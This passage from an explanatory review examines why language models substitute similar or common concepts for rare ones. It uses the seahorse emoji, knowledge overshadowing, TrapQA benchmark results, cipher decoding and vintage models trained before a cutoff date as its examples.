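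Arthur and colleagues tested this kind of averaging and a version that uses the dictionary to adjust the network's scores before softmax. Translations improved by 2.0 to 2.3 points across two corpora on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. That is a solid gain, but BLEU covers every word in a sentence, so it doesn't show how many errors like "Norway" disappeared.

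Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, blame part of the problem on the logit itself. An inner product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them:

$$h \cdot v_w = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v_w \rVert \cos\theta.$$

Some researchers argue that scoring words by dot product rewards common words more than it should. The score is the length of the model's state times the length of the word's vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer vector can make up for a worse match in direction. With invented numbers, suppose the state has a length of 5. The vector for "Tunisia" has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the state, while the vector for the more common "Norway" has a length of 1.3 and a cosine of 0.8. "Norway" then scores 5.2 and "Tunisia" 4.5, even though "Tunisia" is closer to the state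 in direction.

Nguyen and Chiang fix the lengths of the state and output vectors at a constant value. If every output vector in the example had a length of 1, "Tunisia" would still score 4.5 but "Norway" would drop to 4.0. They report that fixing the lengths helps. This supports their diagnosis better than the dictionary result does, because fixing the lengths adds no new information about any word. They also add a small module that links source words more directly to their translations, which makes rare translations easier to memorise.

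Earlier translation systems handled unknown words more crudely, using a single "unk" symbol for every word outside their small vocabularies, as Luong, Sutskever and colleagues explain in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014). Luong and colleagues trained a system to output, for each unknown word, the position of the matching word in the source sentence. A separate program then looked that word up in a dictionary. This raised BLEU by up to 2.8 points on English-to-French translation.

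The "unk" symbol made translations ugly, but it showed where a word was missing from the system's vocabulary. Current models build unfamiliar words from pieces instead, so their output no longer marks which words were unfamiliar. The symbol could not prevent every substitution, because a system could still confuse two countries whose names were both in its vocabulary.

### The seahorse emoji

The invented seahorse example is based on real model behavior. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji, yet many models have replied that it exists and then printed something else. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, investigated this in a 2025 post on vgel.me, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* She begins by asking GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the emoji exists, and all three gave strange answers.

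Part of the failure occurs before any emoji appears, when the model answers "yes" to whether a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (duncan.dev) quotes two possible reasons from Vogel. Many people also believe that the emoji exists, so the corpus may contain the claim. Alternatively, the model may generalise from the other sea animals that have emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. If the claim is in the corpus, the "yes" repeats a falsehood, and only the emoji that follows is a substitution.

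Vogel then examined the emoji itself with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. A network builds its state in layers, each of which adds something to the result of the one before. Normally only the final state meets the output vectors. The lens applies them to the earlier states as well. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) writes this as

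$$p(\cdot \mid h^{\ell}) = \operatorname{softmax}(O h^{\ell}),$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $O$ is the table of all the output vectors. In the invented example, a state of (1, 1, 0) halfway through the network would score 1.5 for the horse, 1 for the fish and 0 for the car. The lens would show that the model had represented a sea animal and a horse but not yet an emoji.

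*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found late layers build something that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji". This state is about right, but no token matches it at the last step. The web page *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces a similar explanation by Brian Huang. To output "hello", a network needs a state close to the output vector for "hello". For a seahorse emoji, it combines the two parts into a state, as it would for an emoji that exists, but some other token gets the highest score.

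Spicker describes that token as the nearest one, which is slightly misleading because the last step ranks tokens by inner product. A token with a long vector can therefore rank above one whose vector is closer to the state. In the invented example, the fish and the horse are equally close to the state, so the choice between them depends on frequency.

*interpreting GPT* also cautions that the logit lens shows only some of what happens inside the network. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call it "often brittle". Their version, which trains a small correction for each layer, gave more reliable readings on models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens can also score well just by predicting common tokens, as the LessWrong post found. That is unlikely to explain why "sea" and "horse" appear in the middle layers,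 since neither is especially common. But their appearance there does not prove that they determine the output. A stronger test would remove the "sea" part of the state and check whether the fish became less likely.

### Why some models correct themselves

The most likely continuation of "here is the seahorse emoji" is an emoji. If the model then prints a tropical fish, for example, the emoji doesn't match the text, and a likely continuation is a correction. The correction usually leads to another attempt, which also fails because the model has no token for a seahorse emoji.

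Spicker lists horses, tropical fish, dolphins and spiral shells among the wrong answers, and says some models print one sea creature after another. He explains that a model can recognise that it has printed a dolphin without recognising that it cannot print a seahorse emoji. For example, in a run on seahorse-bench, a hobby benchmark, gpt-oss-20b proposed the dolphin, noted that it was a dolphin, and then proposed it again several times. In another run, Mistral Small 3.2 replied "Yes!", printed a unicorn, and then said that Unicode had no seahorse.

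Futurism's *In Its Confusion* attributes the behaviour to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give answers that please the user. This could help explain the initial "yes", but it explains less well why the substitute is so often a sea animal or a horse, or why a model would immediately reject its own answer.

Post-training may make it easier for a model to recover after producing a wrong emoji. Teacher forcing does not train a base model to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has generated and can reward a reply that stops and says the emoji does not exist. None of these reports compares the same model before and after such training, so the size of any effect is unknown.

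### Emoji made of several tokens

The invented example gives each emoji its own token, but many real emoji take two or more. Computers usually store an emoji as four bytes, and a model without a token for the whole symbol has to output it in pieces. The horse face, tropical fish and dolphin share their first three bytes, while the car shares only the first two with them.

A model that spells emoji this way could therefore start with a piece that fits dozens of animals and choose between a horse and a fish only at the next piece, where the matching happens again. By then the context contains the beginning of an animal emoji, and the model can't switch to "there isn't one" without leaving a broken character. Spicker mentions that models sometimes print an empty box and suggests this may reflect a gap the model has registered but can't describe. A simpler possibility is that the pieces formed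 a code the user's device couldn't display.

Split emoji are also harder to study because the logit lens works best on a single token, so *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* mostly uses words that one token can identify. If the next token is a fragment that many animal emoji share, the lens can't show which animal the model is about to print.

Spicker describes a similar failure with "ununderstandable", a rare word that follows the normal rules of English. Users in a Reddit thread, which he could not fully verify, reported that models denied it was a word or defined it as "misunderstandable" or "incomprehensible". "Misunderstandable" substitutes a different concept, since a remark can be easy to misunderstand without being impossible to understand. "Incomprehensible" is close enough to be correct, although Spicker counts it as an error.

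### Newer models and the seahorse

At least some 2026 models correctly answer that there is no seahorse emoji. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, where five models vote on a question, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both voted that it doesn't exist and listed sea creatures that do have an emoji. Grok Code Fast 1 had already answered correctly in a 2025 seahorse-bench run. Spicker's statement that models almost never admit the emoji is missing is therefore too strong.

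These are single replies, and one comes from a vendor's undated page, so they can't establish a success rate. They also don't show that the last step works differently now. The missing seahorse emoji became a well-known joke in 2025, and newer training data probably contains many statements that it does not exist. A model that has learned this can answer "no" without reaching the step where it would print an emoji. That would also count against Spicker's view that no amount of factual training data can fix the problem. A fairer test of newer models would use a missing emoji that nobody has written about.

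### Falling back on the average answer

A substitute can also be common without being similar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as a network's input becomes less like its training data, its predictions often drift towards a constant answer. That constant is often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input.

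The best constant prediction depends on the loss. Suppose a network learns to label photographs, of which 60% show dogs, 30% cats and 10% foxes. If it had to give the same probabilities for every photograph, the cross-entropy loss would be lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as it was for the three words in the toy corpus. When the photographs become too blurred to recognise, the network's probabilities should drift towards those shares, so it will probably label a blurred fox "dog". For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, the best constant is the average of the training values.

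Kang and colleagues observed this on eight datasets, with several loss functions and with both older image networks and Transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs and drawings of familiar objects. They support their explanation with experiments and a mathematical analysis of simplified networks. They also show how to use the effect to reduce risk. For example, if training makes a cautious action the best constant answer, a network that falls back on that answer for unfamiliar inputs will act cautiously.

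A language model's fallback would have to be more specific than the best constant prediction over a whole corpus, which would favour words such as "the". Chatbots don't usually answer difficult questions that way. The question is usually familiar even if the name in it is not. If a model has learned nothing about an object but is asked what colour it is, the likely fallback is a common colour. This matches Mallen and colleagues' finding that models often answered "red" for obscure subjects. Back-off in n-gram models is similar. When a context has no counts, the model shortens it and uses what is left.

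The invented emoji example can show the change from similarity to the average. Suppose the vocabulary also has a laughing face, which matches only on "emoji" but is so common that it has a frequency bonus of 1. There is still no seahorse token. The "emoji" number stays at 1, while the strength of the "sea" and "horse" numbers varies:

| Strength of "sea" and "horse" | Fish | Horse | Car | Laughing face |
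|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 52% | 4% | 12% |
| 1 | 25% | 41% | 9% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 34% | 12% | 34% |
| 0 | 16% | 26% | 16% | 43% |

At full strength, the horse is the most probable emoji. At half strength, it is tied with the laughing face, and below that the laughing face is the most probable. At zero, the network represents that an emoji was requested, but not which one, so the probabilities depend only on how common the emoji are, and the fish is no more likely than the car.

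Other theory suggests that unfamiliar inputs can make a network more certain of one answer instead of returning it to an average. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studied simple feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. As an input moves away from the origin in any direction, the network's output approaches a straight line. If the logits keep rising or falling along straight lines, the gaps between them usually widen, and the network becomes more certain.

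The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. A number far larger than any in the training data continues too far in a known direction, while in a blurred photograph the features the network relies on are missing or weak. A question about an unknown person seems more like the photograph, but neither paper establishes what happens inside a chatbot. Many current models also rescale the state to a standard length just before the last step, so the state can't simply shrink. Instead, the parts that identify the concept would have to become a smaller share of it.

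### Telling similarity from the average

Similarity should have the most influence on the substitute when a question combines familiar parts in a way that has no matching token or recorded meaning. For example, "seahorse" and "emoji" are both familiar, as "digital" and "computer" were to talkie. The average should matter most when the type of question is common but the part that identifies the concept, such as an obscure person's name, is unfamiliar.

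Researchers can test whether an error came from similarity or from averaging by changing the missing concept and keeping the rest of the question the same. If the model chooses substitutes by similarity, the wrong answer should change too. For example, a request for a missing furniture emoji should not produce a dolphin. If the model defaults to the average for that type of question, the same few answers should recur, in roughly the proportions in which they answer such questions in the corpus.

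The wrong answers to the seahorse question suggest that models choose substitutes by similarity. They include horses, unicorns, dolphins and tropical fish, but no laughing faces, even though faces are among the most common emoji. This evidence is informal, because people shared the replies they found funny and nobody counted the rest. Answering "red" to a question about colour suggests that the model chose the average, but a fair test would also check whether it chose other colours for objects that resemble, for example, lemons.

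"Norway" is harder to classify. It is similar to "Tunisia" because both are countries, but it could also be a common word after "I come from". To tell which explanation is right, one could give the same system sentences about people from Togo, Bhutan and Paraguay. If it replaced all three countries with Norway, it would be falling back on a common country, whereas if it replaced Togo with Benin, it would be choosing by similarity.

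## When a common concept outweighs a rare one the model knows

A model can fail to use a concept it has learned, whereas the network that translated "Tunisia" as "Norway" may never have learned the rarer word properly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The same models could presumably explain that a car wash needs a car, but text about short distances usually favours walking, and most of the question is about a short distance.

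Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. Suppose a prompt contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Condition $A$ overshadows $B$ if the model answers as though $B$ were missing:

$$p(y \mid AB) \approx p(y \mid A),$$

where $y$ is the answer. In the car-wash question, $A$ is the short distance and $B$ is the car wash. To test for overshadowing, one can delete $B$ and see whether the answer changes. A question about an unnamed place 50 metres away would also get the answer "walk".

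The result often combines parts of two true statements. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. He is famous and North Korean, but he is a politician.

The definition covers only the model's output, so it fits both a model that has learned of no North Korean singers and one that has learned of several but still outputs Kim. The common concept outweighs the rare one only in the second case. Evidence of overshadowing therefore has to include evidence that the model had learned the right answer.

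### Counts in a public corpus

Zhang and colleagues first looked for overshadowing in OLMo-7B and its public training corpus, Dolma. They asked the model for people who met two conditions, such as "outstanding female AI scientists", and compared how often that combination and a more common alternative appeared in the corpus. OLMo's list of female AI scientists included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein.

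In all five of the paper's examples, the alternative appeared more often in the corpus, by 431 to 0 for AI scientists and 11,365 to 7,265 for the relativity question. This fits the explanation, but five selected failures cannot provide an error rate, and the paper did not test equally common conditions for comparison. The count of zero may also understate what OLMo had read, since a text about a female AI scientist need not describe her as one. For the relativity question, the imbalance was less than two to one, so the word "not" may have contributed more to the error than the difference in counts.

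### Controlling how often a fact appears

Controlled training gives better evidence. In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on invented facts about times, places, gender and negated questions. Each training set had a common answer and a rare one. In a sample from the 2025 paper, five unrelated events took place in Dubai and one took place in Istanbul. The descriptions don't hint at either city, so a model can get Istanbul right only by remembering that event.

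The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to a rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the common prompts, where it was correct. If a model answers "Dubai" for 40% of the Istanbul events and 80% of the Dubai events, its relative error rate is 50%. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were:

| Task | 10 common to 1 rare | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
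| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with meaningless strings of tokens, which removes any effect of the models' prior knowledge. Every training statement was true by construction, so the errors cannot come from false statements in the data.

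The 2025 paper turned these results into a formula. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random tokens and varied three quantities one at a time. Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of common statements for each rare one. Relative length, $L$, is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the request, so by their count of seven words $L$ is 7. The third quantity is model size. The relative error rate $R$ rose with the logarithm of each, for example

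$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Every tenfold increase in popularity therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If the rate is 40% at 10 to 1 and 60% at 100 to 1, the formula predicts 80% at 1,000 to 1. It would also predict 120% at 100,000 to 1, so it can hold only over a limited range. Within the range tested, formulas fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts with an average relative error of 8%.

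The effect of length may explain why models miss an important word more easily in a long prompt. When asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive. When the researchers surrounded "a dead cat" with a longer description of the experiment, GPT-4o gave the usual answer of 50%. This is a single pair of prompts, but the result matches the pattern in the controlled runs.

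The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 random-token experiment, models with six or seven billion parameters did worse than the smaller Pythia models, but they also came from different families. Within the Pythia family, the average error rate was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. But at the highest imbalance, the smallest Pythia model did slightly worse than the largest.

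### When training continues

The effect of model size also depends on the stage of training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four Pythia models on similar random-token data and tested them after every pass. In many runs, overshadowing rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began to make these errors sooner but stopped sooner too, so a larger model could look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

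Huang and colleagues link the fall to the share of the training loss that comes from rare statements. If there are five common statements for each rare one, and all start with the same loss, the rare statement accounts for a sixth of the total. If training then cuts the loss on the common statements to a hundredth of its starting value while the loss on the rare one stays the same, the rare statement's share rises to 95%, and further training mostly corrects that statement.

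A larger dataset delayed the recovery because it contained more rare statements to learn. Making the common statements more frequent relative to the rare ones sped it up. The researchers kept the dataset the same size, so a higher ratio also left fewer rare statements in it, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 2025 law. Zhang and colleagues report high error rates in models trained until the loss settled, and neither paper explains why the errors disappeared only in the other study.

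If more training removes the errors, some of these models had not finished learning the rare facts, so their errors were not caused by a common concept outweighing a rare one they knew.

To see what changed inside the networks, Huang and colleagues looked for circuits, the small sets of connections that matter most for a given answer. They focused on attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as overshadowing declined, and some of them disappeared as it increased. In one model, the right answer overtook the common one at the fifth layer, where such a head passed information about the distinguishing token to the next part of the network.

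They then fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts and chose prompts for which it still gave the common answer. When they removed some of the network's connections, the model gave the right answer. This suggests that the model had stored the rare fact but other parts of the network were outweighing it. However, they chose how many connections to remove by searching for the number that most favoured the right answer, and they did not measure how often the method works on other prompts.

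### Contrastive decoding

A simpler remedy leaves the network alone and changes how a program picks from its probabilities. The version in the 2025 paper, called CoDA, deletes words from the prompt one at a time to find one whose removal leaves the common answers just as likely or more so. It then favours answers that depend on that word. For an answer $y$, full prompt $X$ and shortened prompt $X'$, the score is

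$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

Some invented numbers show how this could correct the North Korean example. For simplicity, each name counts as one token. Hyon Song-wol is a North Korean singer.

| Answer | Full prompt | "Singer" deleted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| Hyon Song-wol | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.00 |
| An unrelated name | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 |

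Ordinary greedy decoding would pick Kim. The new score puts Hyon far ahead of him, because the word "singer" makes her 20 times as likely. But it also gives the highest score to a stray name that was extremely unlikely. To prevent this, CoDA considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability given the full prompt. The cutoff here is 0.005, which excludes the stray name.

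Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B. On a random-token test, Mistral's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. On NQ-Swap, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned, Llama's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. On MemoTrap, which asks for familiar proverbs with unfamiliar endings, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. Despite these large gains, the models still failed on more than half of each test.

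The 2024 version used a slightly different formula and cut error rates by between 11.2% and 39.4% in relative terms. The smallest cut was from 86.1% to 76.4%. The method worked less well when the imbalance was greater. For Llama-2-7B on random tokens, the relative cut was 31.6% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 14.0% at 100 to 1.

Contrastive decoding only reweights candidates that the model already ranks as plausible. When it recovers an answer that appeared only in the training data, as in the random-token test, the model must have learned something about that answer. The gain in correct answers is therefore a rough minimum for how many errors occurred because a more common concept outweighed a fact the model had learned. In the remaining errors, the model may never have learned the fact, or may have ranked it too low for the method to help.

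### Scientists whose facts the model knows

The most direct test is to ask about the relevant facts separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* does this with the TrapQA benchmark. Its main part has 2,925 questions, each about two scientists with very similar careers. The description in each question fits both scientists until a final fact rules one out. In one question, the person is a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

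In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model whether Einstein received that prize and whether Witten received it. A model that answered both questions correctly had the facts it needed to choose Witten. The researchers also repeated the main test with profiles of both scientists in the prompt. All tests ran without web search.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors with profiles | Errors when both facts were known |
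|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% |
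| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% |

The last column covers only the questions where the model answered both factual questions correctly. Between 36% and 80% of each model's errors fell in this group, while at most 5.5% occurred when the model got both facts wrong. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions. GPT-5.2 also made errors on 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

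Some of the correct factual answers could be lucky guesses, since each question has only two possible answers. If a model knows one fact and guesses the other at random, it should get both right about as often as it gets only one right. GPT-5.2 with low thinking made 198 errors on questions where it had both facts right and 134 where it had one right. If all 134 come from guessing, luck could also explain about 134 of the 198, leaving 64. The same subtraction leaves 158 errors for Claude with low thinking and 132 for DeepSeek without reasoning, but none for Claude with high thinking or DeepSeek with reasoning. This probably overestimates luck, because some wrong answers come from mistaken beliefs rather than guesses. Even with that overestimate, most of the models seem to have made some errors despite knowing both facts.

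More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot but barely changed GPT-5.2's results. In the Witten example, a model that reasons in writing can first recall that Einstein won the prize and then eliminate him. Once that fact is in the context, the task is closer to the version with profiles, where models made almost no errors.

### A theorem that assumes most of its result

The paper also has a theorem that attributes these errors to frequency in the corpus. By Bayes' rule, the odds between a common but wrong reading and the right one depend on two ratios:

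$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{right})}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two readings are in the corpus, and the second compares how likely the prompt is under each. In the car-wash question, suppose that decisions about distance are 20 times as common as decisions about where a car has to be, but that the mention of a car wash is 100 times as likely if the question is about where the car has to be. The odds for the distance reading are then $20 \times 1/100 = 0.2$, or five to one in favour of driving.

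The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which sets the second ratio to 1. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of walking, whatever else the prompt contains. The theorem also assumes that the wrong reading makes its answer at least as probable as the right reading makes the right answer. Since the paper calls the wrong candidate a shortcut only if it is the more common one, the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its definition and assumptions.

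Taken literally, the assumption also has implausible consequences. Changing "never received the Nobel Prize" to "received the Nobel Prize" would not affect a model's choice between Witten and Einstein. Models would choose wrongly whenever the wrong candidate had the higher prior weight, yet most configurations got about nine in ten questions right. The paper makes the assumption only for the special case in which the model has rarely seen the two candidates together.

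In a version given in an appendix, the prompt can raise or lower each candidate's weight by up to a factor of $B$. The common candidates are then guaranteed to outweigh the rare one if their combined advantage in the corpus exceeds $B^2$, which is 100 to 1 when $B = 10$. This version is more realistic, but testing it requires both $B$ and the corpus advantage, which are unavailable for models with private corpora.

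Even without the theorem, the experiment shows that models can fail to use facts they know. It does not show that frequency is the cause, and one result counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as estimated from Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had an error rate of 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others.

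One possible reason is that models can more easily recall a famous person's record, including the fact that rules that person out. When a model got only one of the two facts right, it made more errors if the fact it missed was about the wrong scientist. The paper suggests that the shortcut is a link between a scientist and a particular award or institution, rather than fame in general. That is plausible, but nobody has counted those links in the models' training data.

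### Everyday questions

TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. In one, a tester is waiting to check the brake battery on a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. There were 211 questions that at least one model got wrong.

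These questions contain the information needed to answer them, so the models probably did not fail for lack of an obscure fact. But the researchers did not check separately whether the models understood each requirement, as they did with the scientists. The tempting answers also came from word associations collected from people, which only roughly reflect what is common in a corpus.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one question, the payroll department scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund. The expected answer is to give payroll a copy, but the user could also let payroll scan the original and then take it back. The paper gives no error rate for the car-wash question itself.

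### Tasks with one right answer

Ciphers avoid disputes about what the user meant. To decode a shift cipher, the reader moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "fgnl" becomes "stay" and "fgnm" becomes "staz". The rule is equally easy to apply to both, but only the first produces a word.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. They found similar effects on other tasks. For example, GPT-4 was better at applying the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than a nearly identical formula that people seldom use.

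If a model is unsure whether a word is "stay" or "staz", "stay" is usually the better guess, but favouring it causes errors when the message is improbable. A model that decoded every letter with certainty would not need to guess, so better reasoning should reduce the effect.

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect of answer probability in GPT-4. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found that the model's accuracy on shift ciphers with such reasoning ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. In a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, McCoy and colleagues (2024) found higher accuracy but still a large gap. o1 decoded about 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. Task frequency affected o1 much less than it had affected earlier models.

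Newer models may decode these short messages almost perfectly, in which case a gap would appear only on harder tasks. TrapQA, which tested later models, suggests that the effect of reasoning still varies. Reasoning removed most of Claude's errors on the scientist questions but few of GPT-5.2's.

### Altered pictures

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar preference in models that take both images and text. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count. The models counted correctly in the original pictures. Their average accuracy on the altered ones was about 17% across seven kinds of image, and about 2% for animals' legs.

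Most wrong answers gave the usual number, such as four legs for a dog with five. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered accuracy. This suggests that the models relied on what they had learned about the subject, because the name doesn't change the number of stripes.

Poor visual perception could still be part of the cause. If a model can recognize a dog but can't distinguish its individual legs, "four" is a good guess, since nearly all dogs have four legs. Correct answers on the original pictures don't rule this out, because a model could give them without counting. A better control would ask the same models to count similar shapes that have no usual number. If they counted five plain bars correctly but reported three stripes on an Adidas-style logo that had four, their knowledge of the logo would be the more likely cause.

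### Odd prompts as slips

A model that answers the common version of an odd question may be making a good guess. Suppose one in 50 people who type a well-known proverb gets a word wrong by accident, while one in 1,000 changes a word on purpose. About 95% of the alterations would then be accidental, so a model that silently restores the usual wording would usually give people what they wanted. A model trained on a corpus full of typing errors would learn this habit.

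Several experiments rule this out as a general explanation. MemoTrap prompts specify the word the proverb must end with, such as a quote that begins "actions speak louder than" and ends in "thoughts". Nobody would write that instruction by accident, yet Llama-2 gave the required ending only 28.8% of the time under greedy decoding. In the random-token experiments, the training data contained no slips, and every rare prompt had its own correct answer.

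In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the neglected condition in questions about celebrities, which makes it much less likely to be a slip. The error rate rose from 80.6% to 82.7% for Mistral-7B and from 82.7% to 83.3% for Llama-2-7B. It fell only for Llama-2-13B, from 86.1% to 80.8%. If these models had been treating the condition as a slip, repeating it should have made a larger and more consistent difference.

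The profiles are the control for the scientist test. Both versions gave the models the same description and the same deciding fact, so a model that took the fact for a slip should have done so in both. With profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors. The altered pictures are also harder to dismiss as slips, because the user asks how many legs are in the picture, and the answer is five even if somebody added the fifth by accident. When Vo and colleagues told the models to rely only on the image or to check their answers, accuracy rose by only about two percentage points.

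The argument is still reasonable for short, casual prompts that give no sign that the odd detail is deliberate. A user who writes about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box might have meant the usual live one. A model could then answer the question as written and add one sentence about the familiar version.

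## Models trained on corpora that lack a concept by design

Researchers could confirm that a model had learned about Einstein's Nobel Prize by asking it in a separate conversation. But they cannot use questions to confirm that a model never encountered a concept in training, because a wrong answer may only mean that the model failed to recall it. They would have to check the corpus, which the developers of most chatbots keep private. A published cutoff date is not enough either. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the cutoffs reported by developers differed from those the models showed in practice.

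Vintage models avoid part of this problem. Their developers train them from scratch on text written before a chosen date, which should exclude all later inventions and events at once. Researchers can then take test questions and their answers from ordinary history books.

### Surprise at later events

If a training cutoff has worked, the model's surprisal should be higher for descriptions of events after it than for descriptions of earlier ones. Levine and colleagues tested this on talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. They measured its surprisal per byte of text on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

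Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's average surprisal was 1.235 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. Over a 50-byte description, the difference is about 18 bits, which makes the later description roughly 360,000 times less probable. Talkie's average rose from 1.138 to 1.605 at its own cutoff. The average for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the centuries, so the later descriptions are not harder to predict in general.

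These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work. They do not show what either model would write about an event after its cutoff, because the test only scores text that the researchers supply.

### talkie's modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern model to compare with talkie. According to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, it has the same architecture as talkie and was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Talkie did about as well as the modern model on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap in knowledge scores roughly halved.

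About half of talkie's disadvantage therefore came from questions about things its corpus was supposed to lack. The other half came from questions that a well-read person of 1930 could have answered, so talkie also fails for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Levine and colleagues suspect that these include the quality of the text and the mix of subjects. Old books exist only on paper, and the software that transcribes scans makes many mistakes. In their experiments, with the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional software's transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. In the project's documentation, talkie-lm also warns that the two corpora cover very different subjects, so any difference between the models could have a cause other than the date.

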